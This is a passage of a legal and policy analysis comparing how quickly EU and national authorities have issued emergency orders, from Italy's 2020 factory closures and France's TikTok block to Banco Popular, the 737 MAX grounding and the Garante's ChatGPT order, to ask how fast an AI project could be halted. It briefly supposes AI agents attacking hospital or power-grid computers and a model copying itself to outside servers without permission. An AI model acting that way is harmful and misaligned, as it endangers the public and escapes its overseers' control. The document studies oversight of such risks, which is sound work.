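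The company could also argue that the Commission should use its existing powers under the AI Act. Article 122 applies "without prejudice to any other procedures" in the treaties, but a Council regulation can still depart from some existing EU laws. The 2022 regulation on energy prices temporarily overrode parts of an electricity directive that Parliament and the Council had adopted together. It let governments set electricity prices below cost, which the directive did not allow. The Council could probably override parts of the AI Act temporarily in the same way, provided it could explain why the act's existing powers were not enough.

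The length of the ban would matter too. In defending the asset regulation, the Council stressed that the prohibition was temporary and reversible. The Commission must review that prohibition every year, starting by the end of 2026, but it ends only if Russia stops the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious economic risk. A pause in AI training would be easy to reverse if the company kept its data and the latest version of the model, but an order to delete a model would be far harder to defend.

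An AI company would find it easier than ExxonMobil to get a court to hear its case. Chamon expected judges to dismiss ExxonMobil's case without ruling on Article 122, because governments had to implement the levy and it applied to whole industries. Neither obstacle would exist if a regulation directly forbade one named company to train a model, and the company would have two months to sue. The Council might therefore prefer a general ban on a type of training, although this would also stop projects that had caused no concern.

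The Council could save time by adopting a framework in advance and activating it during an incident, as it planned to do with the "Union alert" on gas. Chamon argues that even a permanent framework could be lawful if its emergency measures still depended on severe difficulties arising. But Article 122 is for situations that cannot wait, so if the Council had time to prepare an AI framework before any incident, Parliament could reasonably ask why the EU had not passed an ordinary law.

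## National orders that took effect within days: factory closures in 2020 and the TikTok block of 2024

The Council's fastest regulation under Article 122 took about ten days, and it only kept an existing freeze in place. National governments have halted lawful activity across a whole territory within two days of deciding to. Italy closed most of its factories in March 2020, and Spain sent workers in non-essential jobs home a week later. In May 2024 France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia. The factories were not accused of breaking any law, and an AI company might also be acting legally when a government decides that its project must stop.

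### Laws that governments make themselves

Italy and Spain both relied on decree-laws. In Italy, the cabinet adopts the text, the President of the Republic signs it, and the government must submit it to parliament the same day. The decree usually takes effect on publication or the day after. If parliament does not confirm it within 60 days, it loses effect retroactively.

In Spain, the king signs a decree-law, the prime minister countersigns it, and Congress, the lower house, must confirm or repeal it within 30 days. The constitution allows decree-laws only in cases of extraordinary and urgent need, according to the preamble of Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto-ley 10/2020, de 29 de marzo* (2020), the decree-law that sent workers home. Decree-laws may not affect the basic institutions of the state, electoral law, the system of regional government or the rights of citizens set out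 in the constitution's first part. Those rights include freedom of enterprise, so an AI company would probably raise this limit in court.

In Italy, parliament votes on the order after it takes effect, so the government could halt a training run for up to two months before parliament had to decide.

### Italy closes its factories

On 23 February 2020 the Italian government adopted a decree-law that let the prime minister impose measures against COVID-19 by a simpler decree, without a new vote in parliament. Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte issued the first such decree the same day. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri 22 marzo 2020* (2020), at least the eighth, ordered the factory closures. The power it relied on was 28 days old, far newer than the one the Commission used for vaccine exports.

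Conte announced the closures in a televised address late on Saturday 21 March, as The Jordan Times' *Italy shuts factories as daily toll nears 800* (2020) reports. On Sunday he and the health minister signed the decree, the Court of Auditors registered it, and the official gazette published it. It took effect on Monday 23 March. Companies had until Wednesday to finish shutting down and ship goods in stock, so the shutdown was complete four days after the announcement. An AI company could probably comply much sooner, since it mainly has to save the model's current state before stopping a training run.

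The decree suspended all industrial and commercial production except in sectors listed in an annex by Italy's business classification codes. The trade union confederation CGIL immediately complained that the first version of the list treated 800,000 companies with 7.5 million workers as essential. After pressure from the unions, the government restricted call centres and parts of the plastics, paper and chemical industries, according to Barry (2020), in *In drastic move, Italy shuts most factories to halt virus*. The decree allowed the economic development minister to amend the list on his own authority after consulting the finance minister. He did so on 25 March, the day the wind-down period ended.

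Prefects, who represent the central government in each province, decided the cases that the codes left open. A company that supplied an exempt sector could keep operating once it had notified the prefect, unless the prefect suspended its work. The same applied to plants that could not stop without serious damage or a risk of accidents. Aerospace and defence companies, and others of strategic importance to the economy, needed the prefect's permission first. In most borderline cases, work could continue unless an official intervened, the reverse of the EU's rule for vaccine exports. This spared prefects thousands of decisions in the first days, but it let companies stay open based on their own description of their work.

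An AI developer could have kept operating under this decree. The annex exempted information and communication services and scientific research and development, and a separate clause let any suspended business continue if its staff could work remotely. A government that wanted to stop an AI project could copy the procedure but would need a new text, which could be shorter because an order against one company does not need a list of exemptions for the rest of the economy.

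The closures were also far more expensive than halting one AI project would be. The industry association Confindustria expected them to cost €70 billion to €100 billion a month if 70% of companies closed, Barry reports. But by the evening of Conte's address, Italy had recorded 4,825 deaths, more than a third of the world total. The paperwork for the closures took about a day, but the government signed the decree 51 days after declaring a state of emergency on 31 January.

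Some companies had already stopped on their own. Fiat Chrysler had shut down most of its Italian production, and Ferrari was converting part of its factory to help make respirators. The decree was due to expire on 3 April, but a further decree on 1 April extended the closures to 13 April, according to the Camera di Commercio di Lecce (2020), a local chamber of commerce.

### Spain sends its workers home

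Spain reached the same result through labour law. On Saturday 28 March 2020, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced that everyone in a non-essential job would have to stay at home from Monday. He had informed employers and unions beforehand. The cabinet would approve the measure by video conference on Sunday, according to the statement from his office, *President of the Government announces suspension of non-essential activities* (La Moncloa, 2020).

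The decree-law appeared in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, on Sunday and entered into force the same day. The issue was digitally signed at 23:31, less than half an hour before the measure began to apply. Employers had known about the plan for a day but could not read the binding text until then. Companies that could not stop immediately were allowed to bring in staff on Monday, solely to wind down. The government issued criteria for interpreting the rules on Monday, after they had begun to apply.

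The decree-law put employees on compulsory paid leave until 9 April and let employers recover the lost hours by the end of the year. It did not forbid companies to operate, and they could keep the minimum staff they would have on a weekend or public holiday. Anyone able to work remotely was exempt, and a separate exemption covered essential computing services. Sending workers home stops a car plant but would barely affect an AI model in training. Few people have to be in the building for training to continue, so a stop order for AI has to forbid the computation itself.

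Congress confirmed the decree-law on 9 April (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2020). That was well within the 30-day limit, but it was also the last day of the leave, so a vote against would have changed little. Parliament later replaced the decree-law with an ordinary law dated 12 April 2021, a year after the leave had ended.

### Why some governments reacted sooner

Spain announced its shutdown exactly a week after Italy. Much of that gap was probably due to the timing of the epidemic, since Barry reported that other Western democracies were at least a week or two behind Italy in infections. But some governments also waited longer than others with similar infection numbers.

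*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) compares how soon European countries announced school closures, national lockdowns and states of emergency. More centralised countries acted faster, as did those with a separate health ministry or a health minister with medical training. Countries with more effective governments and higher social trust tended to act later. The researchers suggest that these governments may have been too confident in their ability to cope.

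Governments also copied one another. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg, Arora-Jonsson and colleagues (2020) studied members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that a government's decision to impose restrictions depended strongly on what other countries had already done. Stronger democracies were slower to start but more likely to follow their neighbours.

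Both results are correlations from a few dozen countries in a single pandemic, so they are weak evidence about AI. They do suggest that the first government to halt an AI project would hesitate longest, and that others might follow quickly. A minister with technical training might also help, though few governments have an AI ministry comparable to a health ministry.

### Blocking TikTok in New Caledonia

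Riots broke out on 13 May 2024 in New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific, while the French parliament was debating who should be allowed to vote in local elections there. Armed groups fought in the streets, several people died, and prisoners mutinied in Nouméa, the capital.

The prime minister decided on 14 May to block TikTok, according to the Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court. He announced the block the next day, and it began that same day. The territory's post and telecommunications office carried out much of the technical work, so the government did not need TikTok's cooperation. Corte Costituzionale's *Conseil d'État, n. 494320 del 23 maggio 2024* (2024), a note by the research service of Italy's constitutional court, describes the block as unprecedented in Europe.

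| Order | Counted from | Time to order | Time to effect | From announcement to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's factory closures | State of emergency, 31 January 2020 | 51 days | 52 days, or 54 with winding down | 2 to 4 days |
| Spain's compulsory leave | State of alarm, 14 March 2020 | 15 days | 16 days, or 17 with winding down | 2 to 3 days |
| TikTok block | Start of the riots, 13 May 2024 | 1 day | 2 days | same day |

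The starting points are hard to compare because the riots were a sudden event, while Italy and Spain were already managing a crisis when they declared their emergencies. The last column is easier to compare, and its entries are similar for all three governments.

France acted quickly partly because the prime minister put so little in writing. The associations that went to court had to work out what he had decided from his statements and the press. La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance* (2024), a court filing by a digital rights group, challenges a decision that the prime minister reportedly took on 14 May. The human rights group Ligue des droits de l'homme initially attributed the block to the interior minister and dated it to 15 May. An AI company would need more detail, because it could not comply with an order without knowing which models and data centres it covered.

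A block of this kind would not stop an AI model either, because it cuts off users in one territory while the model continues to run on servers elsewhere. It could keep the public away from a dangerous chatbot, but a training run or an agent already attacking other computers would continue unless the government had power over the data centre.

### Exceptional circumstances

France declared a state of emergency in New Caledonia on the evening of 15 May. The 1955 law on states of emergency lets the interior minister block an online service, but only if the service incites or glorifies terrorism. The government did not claim that TikTok did either, and instead based its block of TikTok on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French courts developed during the First World War. The doctrine lets officials do whatever an emergency requires if existing law gives them no adequate way to act.

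On 17 May, La Quadrature du Net and other claimants asked for an urgent ruling on the TikTok block. The urgent applications judge heard the case on 21 May and rejected the requests on 23 May. According to the order of the Conseil d'État (2024), an interference with a fundamental freedom does not by itself establish urgency, and the claimants had shown no specific reason why they needed immediate help. The judge noted that other networks, the press and broadcasters were unaffected, and that the government had promised to lift the block as soon as the unrest ended. By then six people had died and more than 170 had been injured. The judge did not decide whether the block was lawful.

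The prime minister lifted the TikTok block on 29 May 2024, two weeks after it began. La Quadrature du Net complained in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* that access took more than 24 hours to return after the state of emergency ended.

The full ruling came on 1 April 2025, ten months after the block ended. The court first accepted that the riots were exceptional circumstances and that the government could use the old doctrine alongside a state of emergency. It also rejected an argument based on the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires restrictions on free expression to have a basis in law. The judges considered their own long-standing case law a sufficient and foreseeable basis.

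The Conseil d'État then set three conditions for blocking a whole online service without a statute, summarised in its *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*. The block must be indispensable for dealing with particularly serious events. No technical alternative that restricts rights less can be immediately available. The block may last only until officials have had the time they need to find such an alternative and put it in place.

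The block did not meet the last condition. The prime minister had been entitled to impose a temporary shutdown, because violent content was spreading quickly and he had no other technical means immediately available. But he had ordered a total block for as long as the unrest lasted, rather than only until a milder measure was possible, such as disabling some of the app's functions. The court annulled the decision and ordered the state to pay €3,000 in costs in each of three cases.

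The government could have avoided this fault without losing any time by setting an end date and asking TikTok during the first days whether a partial restriction would work. An AI stop order could likewise be limited to, say, two weeks while officials check whether disconnecting the company's agents from the internet would be enough.

Critics are mainly concerned that the court allowed the government to block online services in situations beyond those Parliament had listed in the 1955 law. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) argues that the executive can now expand its own emergency powers, restrained only by a late court review. Under this doctrine, a French prime minister might not need an AI law to act in an AI crisis. The ruling mentions threats to public health, to essential services and to the functioning of public authorities, and AI agents that disabled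 hospitals or power grids could fit that description. A model still in training would be a harder case, as it would be under Article 122.

The case is weaker evidence of what France could do at home, because New Caledonia is associated with the EU but is not part of it, and most EU law does not apply there. The ruling cites no EU law. In mainland France the government would also have to respect the AI Act and EU rules on online services, which limit what one member state may do to a company established in another.

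### When legality costs time

In Spain, the legal problem concerned the state of alarm, the emergency regime that the government had declared on 14 March 2020. More than 50 members of Congress from the right-wing party Vox challenged it (Tribunal Constitucional, *Sentencia 148/2021, de 14 de julio de 2021*, 2021). Sixteen months after the declaration, the Constitutional Court annulled the general ban on leaving home and part of the rules on closing businesses. The challenge did not cover the decree-law on compulsory leave.

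According to Muñoz Gómez, in *El control de constitucionalidad del estado de alarma*, the Spanish court held that the lockdown had suspended freedom of movement, which a state of alarm only allows the government to limit. Suspending the right would have required a state of exception. The Spanish government can declare a state of alarm alone for the first 15 days, but Congress must authorise a state of exception before it begins. On the court's reading, a lawful lockdown would therefore have had to wait for a parliamentary vote, whereas the French government could have made its order lawful by adding a few lines of text.

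The Constitutional Court abandoned this position in a judgment of 5 November 2024 (Garrido López, 2026, *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos fundamentales en situaciones de emergencia*). The case concerned a Galician health law. El Periódico de Ceuta reports that, under the new doctrine, severity alone does not make a measure a suspension of rights, and a state of alarm can be enough for severe measures. For more than three years before that judgment, a Spanish government planning another lockdown had reason to go to Congress first. An order against one AI company would restrict far fewer people and might never have raised this problem.

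Both rulings against the governments came long after the restrictions had ended, so neither shortened them. Only an urgent ruling could have lifted them sooner. An AI company would be better placed to obtain one than the claimants in the TikTok case, because it could show what each day of a halted training run cost it in idle computing capacity and lost customers. The judge would still weigh those losses against the public interest in keeping the order, and could well leave it in place if the danger was visible.

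## EU decisions taken within hours: Banco Popular in 2017 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019

EU bodies have also acted within hours, in two fields where the law already provided for it. On 7 June 2017 the European Commission approved the forced sale of a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular, 77 minutes after it received the final plan, though officials had worked on the case for weeks. On 12 March 2019 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all flights of the Boeing 737 MAX in Europe, two days after one had crashed and after several national authorities had already grounded the aircraft.

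### The night of 6 June 2017

Banco Popular headed the sixth-largest banking group in Spain. In February 2017 it reported losses of almost €3.5 billion for the previous year, and customers withdrew their money in several waves that spring. On the morning of 5 June it asked Spain's central bank for an emergency loan, and that afternoon for a larger one. The central bank paid out part of the money and then said it could not provide more.

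Four authorities took part in what followed. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. When one of these banks fails, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, decides how to deal with it, a process called resolution. The Commission approves the Board's plan, known as a resolution scheme, and a national authority, in Spain a public fund called FROB, carries it out. The times below come from *Algebris (UK) and Anchorage Capital Group v Commission* (2022), a judgment of the General Court of the European Union in a case that two investment fund managers brought against the sale.

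| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June | The ECB finds that the bank is failing or likely to fail, and the bank's own board agrees. BBVA, one of two remaining bidders, drops out |
| 5.30 pm | Commission departments begin work that lasts until morning |
| 6.59 pm | The Commission receives a draft of the scheme |
| Midnight | FROB's deadline for bids |
| 7 June, 12.33 am | The Commission receives another draft |
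| 3.12 am | Santander, a larger Spanish bank, offers one euro |
| 5.13 am | The Board sends the adopted scheme to the Commission |
| 6.30 am | The Commission endorses it |
| 7.00 am | Markets open |

The scheme wiped out Banco Popular's shareholders and the holders of some of its riskier bonds, and transferred the whole bank to Santander. Customers could keep using the bank as normal, and the sale used no public funds, according to the Single Resolution Board (2017). The scheme was meant to keep the bank's services running under a new owner, whereas an AI stop order would halt an activity. That should be simpler in one respect, because officials would not have to value the company or find a buyer overnight.

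*Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* consists of five short recitals and two one-sentence articles. Its reasoning is essentially that the Commission agrees with the Single Resolution Board.

The Commission approved the resolution scheme for Banco Popular 77 minutes after receiving it, and less than two days after the bank first asked for an emergency loan. But the Board had told the Commission on 2 May, 36 days before the decision, that the bank was short of cash and might need resolution. The bank had disclosed its losses 124 days before the decision.

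### Deadlines written into the law

Article 18 of Regulation 806/2014, the EU law on resolving banks, sets three conditions for resolution. The bank must be failing or likely to fail, there must be no reasonable prospect that a private or supervisory measure would save it in time, and resolution must be necessary in the public interest. The ECB normally assesses the first condition. If it does not, the Board can do so after giving the ECB three days' notice. The law defines failure concretely. For example, a bank is failing if it will soon be unable to pay its debts as they fall due, as the ECB found with Banco Popular in June 2017.

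Once the Board has adopted a resolution scheme, the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission may also ask the Council to object because resolution is not in the public interest, or to approve or reject a major change in the amount taken from a fund that banks pay into. The Council decides by simple majority, a lower threshold than an Article 122 regulation requires. The Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016/228* (2016) provides for a written vote because the deadline is so short. If the Commission or the Council objects to part of the scheme, the Board has eight hours to amend the scheme. If the Council finds that resolution is not in the public interest, the bank goes into ordinary liquidation under national law.

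The law also lets the Board act on incomplete information. An independent expert must normally value the bank before resolution, but a provisional valuation is enough if time is short. The accounting firm Deloitte delivered one on 6 June. Its best estimate of Banco Popular's value was minus €2 billion, within a range from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion. The Board went ahead with the resolution. A year later, Deloitte examined whether investors would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. The Board decided in March 2020 that they were owed no compensation, and the General Court has since upheld that decision, as the Single Resolution Board reports.

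An AI law could likewise allow a short suspension based on a provisional risk assessment, and leave the full assessment and any compensation for later. Officials may find it easier to sign an order quickly if the law specifies how a company will be compensated for a mistaken one.

### Five weeks of preparation

The Board had adopted a resolution plan for Banco Popular in December 2016, six months before the bank failed. The plan's preferred strategy was a "bail-in", in which a bank's creditors absorb its losses and provide it with new capital. The Board chose a sale instead, and the General Court noted that the final scheme was not based on the plan. The work done in May and June 2017 probably mattered more than the plan.

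The Board hired Deloitte on 23 May and demanded information from the bank the next day. On 3 June it told FROB to approach five potential buyers. Two declined and the ECB excluded a third. The other two signed confidentiality agreements on 4 June and saw the bank's data on 5 June, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024). The Commission met the Board several times from 22 May and daily from 30 May. The Commission has a permanent observer at the Board with access to all documents, and on 6 June its experts were in the Board's offices helping to write the scheme.

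This work became harder after news of it leaked. On 31 May Reuters reported that a senior bank watchdog had warned EU officials that Banco Popular might have to be wound down. The Board disputed the article the same day, but the ECB later described the deposits lost since 31 May as particularly significant. The leak may have shortened the time the authorities had by several days.

EU legislators have since made early preparation part of the law. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2026) requires supervisors to notify the Board as early as possible of a material risk that a bank will fail. The Board and the supervisor must then meet regularly, and they can inspect the bank's premises. The Board may also look for buyers and have the national authority draft a preliminary scheme before anyone has declared the bank failing.

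### Who answers for the decision

The two fund managers argued that the Commission could not have examined the scheme in 77 minutes and had rubber-stamped it. The General Court rejected this because the Commission had taken part in the preparation and already knew the essential content. The Commission showed this with meeting minutes, internal reports and emails, including the emails that delivered the drafts overnight. The judges added that 24 hours is a maximum, which suits a failure at a weekend. When a bank fails on a weekday, the authorities have to finish before it opens in the morning.

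In June 2022 the General Court dismissed all five actions it had chosen to decide first, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022). The court explained that on complex economic and technical questions, judges check whether the facts are accurate and whether the authority made a manifest error, but do not replace the authority's assessment with their own. An AI company that disputed the Commission's view of a model's dangers would probably face the same standard.

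The dispute over responsibility goes back to *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment that prevents EU institutions from giving agencies broad discretionary powers. They may give an agency executive powers if the criteria for using them are precise enough for strict review. While Regulation 806/2014 was a draft, the Council's lawyers warned that some of the Board's powers were not purely technical. Legislators responded by requiring the Commission, and in some cases the Council, to approve the discretionary parts of each scheme.

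In June 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Board's scheme had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it, so investors had to sue the Commission, which must defend the whole decision in court. Two years earlier, the General Court had allowed an action against the Board. For Banco Popular, the time to order therefore ended at 6.30 am, when the Commission endorsed the scheme, not when the Board adopted it. The Board can decide by itself only when it leaves a failing bank to ordinary insolvency. In December 2025 the Court confirmed that such a decision needs no other institution's approval, as the Board noted.

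*Meroni* would also constrain an EU agency for AI. If the agency had to weigh a model's risks against its economic benefits and the interests of several governments, the Commission would probably have to approve each stop order. The agency could act alone if the law gave it a narrow test, such as whether a model had copied itself to outside servers without permission. Approval need not take long if Commission staff follow the case from the start.

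### Grounding the 737 MAX

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on Sunday 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The aircraft was a 737 MAX 8, the same model as the Lion Air plane that had crashed fatally the previous October.

National authorities acted first. China and several other countries had already grounded the 737 MAX or closed their airspace to it when EASA suspended its flights on 12 March, according to AIN's *EASA Suspends Boeing 737 Max Operations In and To Europe* (2019). The Flight Safety Foundation lists France, Germany and the United Kingdom, then still in the EU, among the countries that took similar action.

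EASA says the suspension took effect at 19:00 UTC on Tuesday, or 8 pm in Brussels. AIN reports that EASA published its order at 7 pm Brussels time, which would have given airlines an hour's notice. The United States grounded the aircraft only after EASA did.

EASA issued two orders. The first, the two-page *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019), suspended all flights of the 737-8 and 737-9 in Europe. EASA issued it on behalf of the EU, its member states and the non-EU countries that take part in EASA's work, under a 2018 regulation and a more detailed one on aircraft airworthiness. The second suspended commercial flights of these aircraft into, within or out of the EU by non-EU airlines. Without it, a foreign airline could have continued to land a 737 MAX in any member state that had not closed its own airspace.

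Nobody yet knew why the aircraft had crashed. In its second order, *SD 2019-01* (2019), EASA wrote that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events", and this was enough for a precautionary suspension. An AI authority that had to prove how a model caused harm before acting would usually take much longer, because even developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour within days.

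The national authorities could act without EASA because each state controls its own airspace. EU aviation law also lets a member state react immediately to a serious safety problem, as long as it informs the Commission, EASA and the other member states. A national authority only had to decide whether the 737 MAX should fly over one country, while EASA had to write orders that worked for every member state and for foreign airlines. Each national authority also answered to a public that had just heard about the crash.

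EASA may also have hesitated to contradict the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees the design of Boeing aircraft. The FAA had ordered safety measures after the Lion Air crash. After the Ethiopian crash, it issued a notice on Boeing's progress with further measures but at first let the aircraft keep flying. Each country that grounded the 737 MAX made it easier for the next to disagree with the FAA, much as each government that adopted pandemic measures later made it easier for others to follow. EASA's decision shows that an EU body can stop a product before the manufacturer's home regulator does, which is relevant to AI because many leading developers are also American.

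It mattered little in practice that some member states acted before EASA. EASA's order came on the same day as theirs and also covered the member states that had not yet acted. For an aircraft that crosses borders every few hours, that wider coverage was worth a short delay. But if an AI agent is attacking hospital computers, a national order issued a few hours earlier could prevent real damage.

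### Which of these conditions exist for AI models

Both EU bodies had a power written for the kind of emergency they faced. The AI Act also gives the Commission powers, but it sets no deadline like the 24-hour one for banks. In June 2017 the Commission, the Board and FROB all knew they had to finish by 7 am, because Banco Popular could not open that morning without a new owner. An AI incident may have no such cutoff, and officials could then keep asking for more tests.

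A power also needs a clear threshold, or officials may not use it. According to the 2026 banking law, supervisors have seldom used their powers to intervene early in a struggling bank, partly because it was unclear when those powers applied. Resolution was fast for Banco Popular, but according to the same law, authorities seldom use it and usually deal with the failure of small and medium-sized banks through national measures. Defining when an AI model is too dangerous to run would be much harder than defining when a bank can no longer pay its debts.

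The Commission can take urgent decisions by written procedure, without a meeting of all the commissioners, and it approved the sale of Banco Popular that way. It could use the same procedure for an order under the AI Act. But no body plays the role for AI that the ECB plays in bank failures. The ECB monitors banks continuously, and when it formally finds that one is failing or likely to fail, the other authorities know it is time to act. If the same officials have to investigate the model, judge the danger and draft the order, they are likely to need longer.

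Having technical staff who already know the case is probably the rarest of these conditions. Supervisors receive regular figures from every large bank, and EASA held technical files on the 737 MAX and had followed the response to the Lion Air crash for more than four months. An AI company, however, may discover dangerous behaviour in a model that no official has examined. The AI Office would then have to start by questioning the company, which is the stage the Board had reached two weeks before the sale of Banco Popular.

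EASA's directive applied to the "737-8 and 737-9 aeroplanes, all serial numbers" (EASA, 2019), and every airline knew which of its aircraft that meant. A commercial AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is similarly easy to identify, and the developer can switch it off. A model in training is harder to identify because it may not have a public name yet and changes from day to day. The order would have to name the training run or the computers it uses, and forbid the company from restarting the same work elsewhere.

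The hardest case is a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are already public. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter a copy, and no register lists the copies. Within hours, the Commission could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but existing copies would continue to work.

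## Italian and Commission orders against AI and online services

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking the chatbot there. The model behind it ran only on servers under OpenAI's control, so there were no outside copies to track down. More recently, the Italian competition authority and the European Commission each ordered Meta to keep its messaging service WhatsApp open to rival AI assistants. The WhatsApp case allows a direct comparison of a national authority and the Commission on the same facts.

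### Ten days from the leak to the order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment-related data of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, according to a note by the law firm Clifford Chance, *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023). The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of the leak from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

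Ten days after the leak, the Garante's president signed an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023).

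The Garante had banned only the processing of personal data through ChatGPT. But a chatbot can hardly work without processing what people type, so OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. It had done so by 6 April, the date of Clifford Chance's note, which means the suspension came at most 17 days after the leak, and probably sooner.

The Garante gave four reasons. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. ChatGPT's answers were not always accurate, and nothing kept children under 13 from signing up. None of these reasons concerned the leak. The problems probably dated back to ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, 120 days before the order, but the leak brought them to the Garante's attention. Officials might likewise overlook weaknesses at an AI developer for months and act only after a visible incident.

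### One signature first, questions later

The Garante's internal rules let its president act alone in urgent cases. The full board ratified the order on 8 April, nine days after he signed it, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order was two pages long and relied on preliminary findings. The Garante sent OpenAI its first list of questions on 4 April, five days after the order. OpenAI had 20 days to submit its arguments and 60 days to go to court. Clifford Chance describes the approach as "stop the processing first – investigate later", and says the Garante had taken several such urgent measures in recent years, especially after cyber incidents.

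The Garante did not have to consult other countries either. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one member state deals mostly with that state's authority, and other authorities have to work through it. OpenAI had no such base in March 2023, so each national authority could act on its own territory. Many large American technology firms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority takes the lead. Even then, Article 66 lets any other national authority impose urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

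Data protection authorities coordinated after Italy had issued its order. Authorities in France, Germany and Ireland asked their Italian colleagues about the basis for the ban, Clifford Chance reports. Two weeks after the order, the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, according to a Garante notice that Mauro reposted in *ChatGPT*.

Some lawyers doubted that the matter was so urgent. In a mailing list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino objected that the president had signed alone without explaining why the board could not meet in time. The objection has some merit, because ten days had passed since the leak. The president could have given reasons in a sentence or two, which would have taken almost no time and made the order easier to defend in court.

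### How ChatGPT came back

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante's board, and its managers spoke to the board by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions and promised to suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of personal data, let people object to that use, and ask users in Italy for their age. It also had to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said correction was technically impossible and offered deletion.

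On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had complied, and the Garante declared itself satisfied the same day, 29 days after the order. The last two conditions, an information campaign and age verification, caused more trouble. OpenAI was supposed to agree the campaign with the Garante in advance, but placed notices in two newspapers without doing so. The Garante protested on 18 May and still considered the company's plans inadequate on 22 June. OpenAI waited until 29 September, a day before the deadline, to say how it would verify users' ages. By then the Garante had lifted the suspension of the service, its strongest means of pressure. A regulator that halts an AI project may want to settle every important condition before letting it resume.

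The Garante fined OpenAI in its final decision on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the urgent order, so the fine played no part in stopping the service. OpenAI contested the fine in court.

The Garante used its urgent powers again in late January 2025, against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It asked the companies behind the chatbot for information, they replied that EU law did not apply to them, and within days of its request the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante had leverage over OpenAI because OpenAI wanted to return to Italy, but a company that denies the regulator's authority has less reason to cooperate. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, so people in Italy could still run their own copies.

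### WhatsApp: two authorities on the same facts

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar companies from offering general-purpose AI assistants on the service. The ban applied to newcomers immediately. Assistants already on WhatsApp, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and the Spanish-made Luzia, had until 15 January 2026, after which only Meta's own assistant would remain.

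Both the Italian competition authority (AGCM) and the Commission responded with interim measures, which are temporary orders that an authority issues before it has finished investigating. The table compares their procedures. The Italian dates come from two AGCM decisions, one that opened the interim procedure (AGCM, 2025) and one that imposed the measures (AGCM, 2025). The Commission dates come from the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) and PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

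| Step | AGCM | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Meta changes its terms | 15 October 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Authority opens a case on the new terms | 25 November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Authority sets out its preliminary case | 25 November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Meta responds in writing | 5 December 2025 | 2 March 2026 |
| Authority revises its case | not needed | 15 April 2026 |
| Hearing | 16 December 2025 | 5 May 2026 |
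| Order | 22 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
| Time to order | 68 days | 237 days |

The AGCM was 169 days (about five and a half months) faster than the Commission. If the count starts when each authority opened its case on the new terms, the AGCM took 27 days and the Commission about six months.

The Italian order came 24 days before the existing assistants were due to lose access, but in the other countries the ban took full effect on 15 January, before the Commission had sent Meta its objections. Meta readmitted rivals on 4 March, but for a fee that the Commission considered equivalent to a ban.

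Even the AGCM, at 68 days, was much slower than the Garante, which took ten. The AGCM heard Meta before deciding, while the Garante first questioned OpenAI after issuing its order. But the AGCM had a date to work towards, as the bank authorities did in 2017, and it could hold a hearing and still act before most of the harm occurred. An authority could not do both if an AI agent were already attacking other computers.

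### Why the Commission took longer

Both authorities apply almost the same legal test, so the test does not explain the difference. Each must find an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Their reasoning was also similar. The AGCM argued that WhatsApp users would get used to Meta AI and that the assistant would improve by learning from conversations its rivals never saw, effects that a final ruling could not undo.

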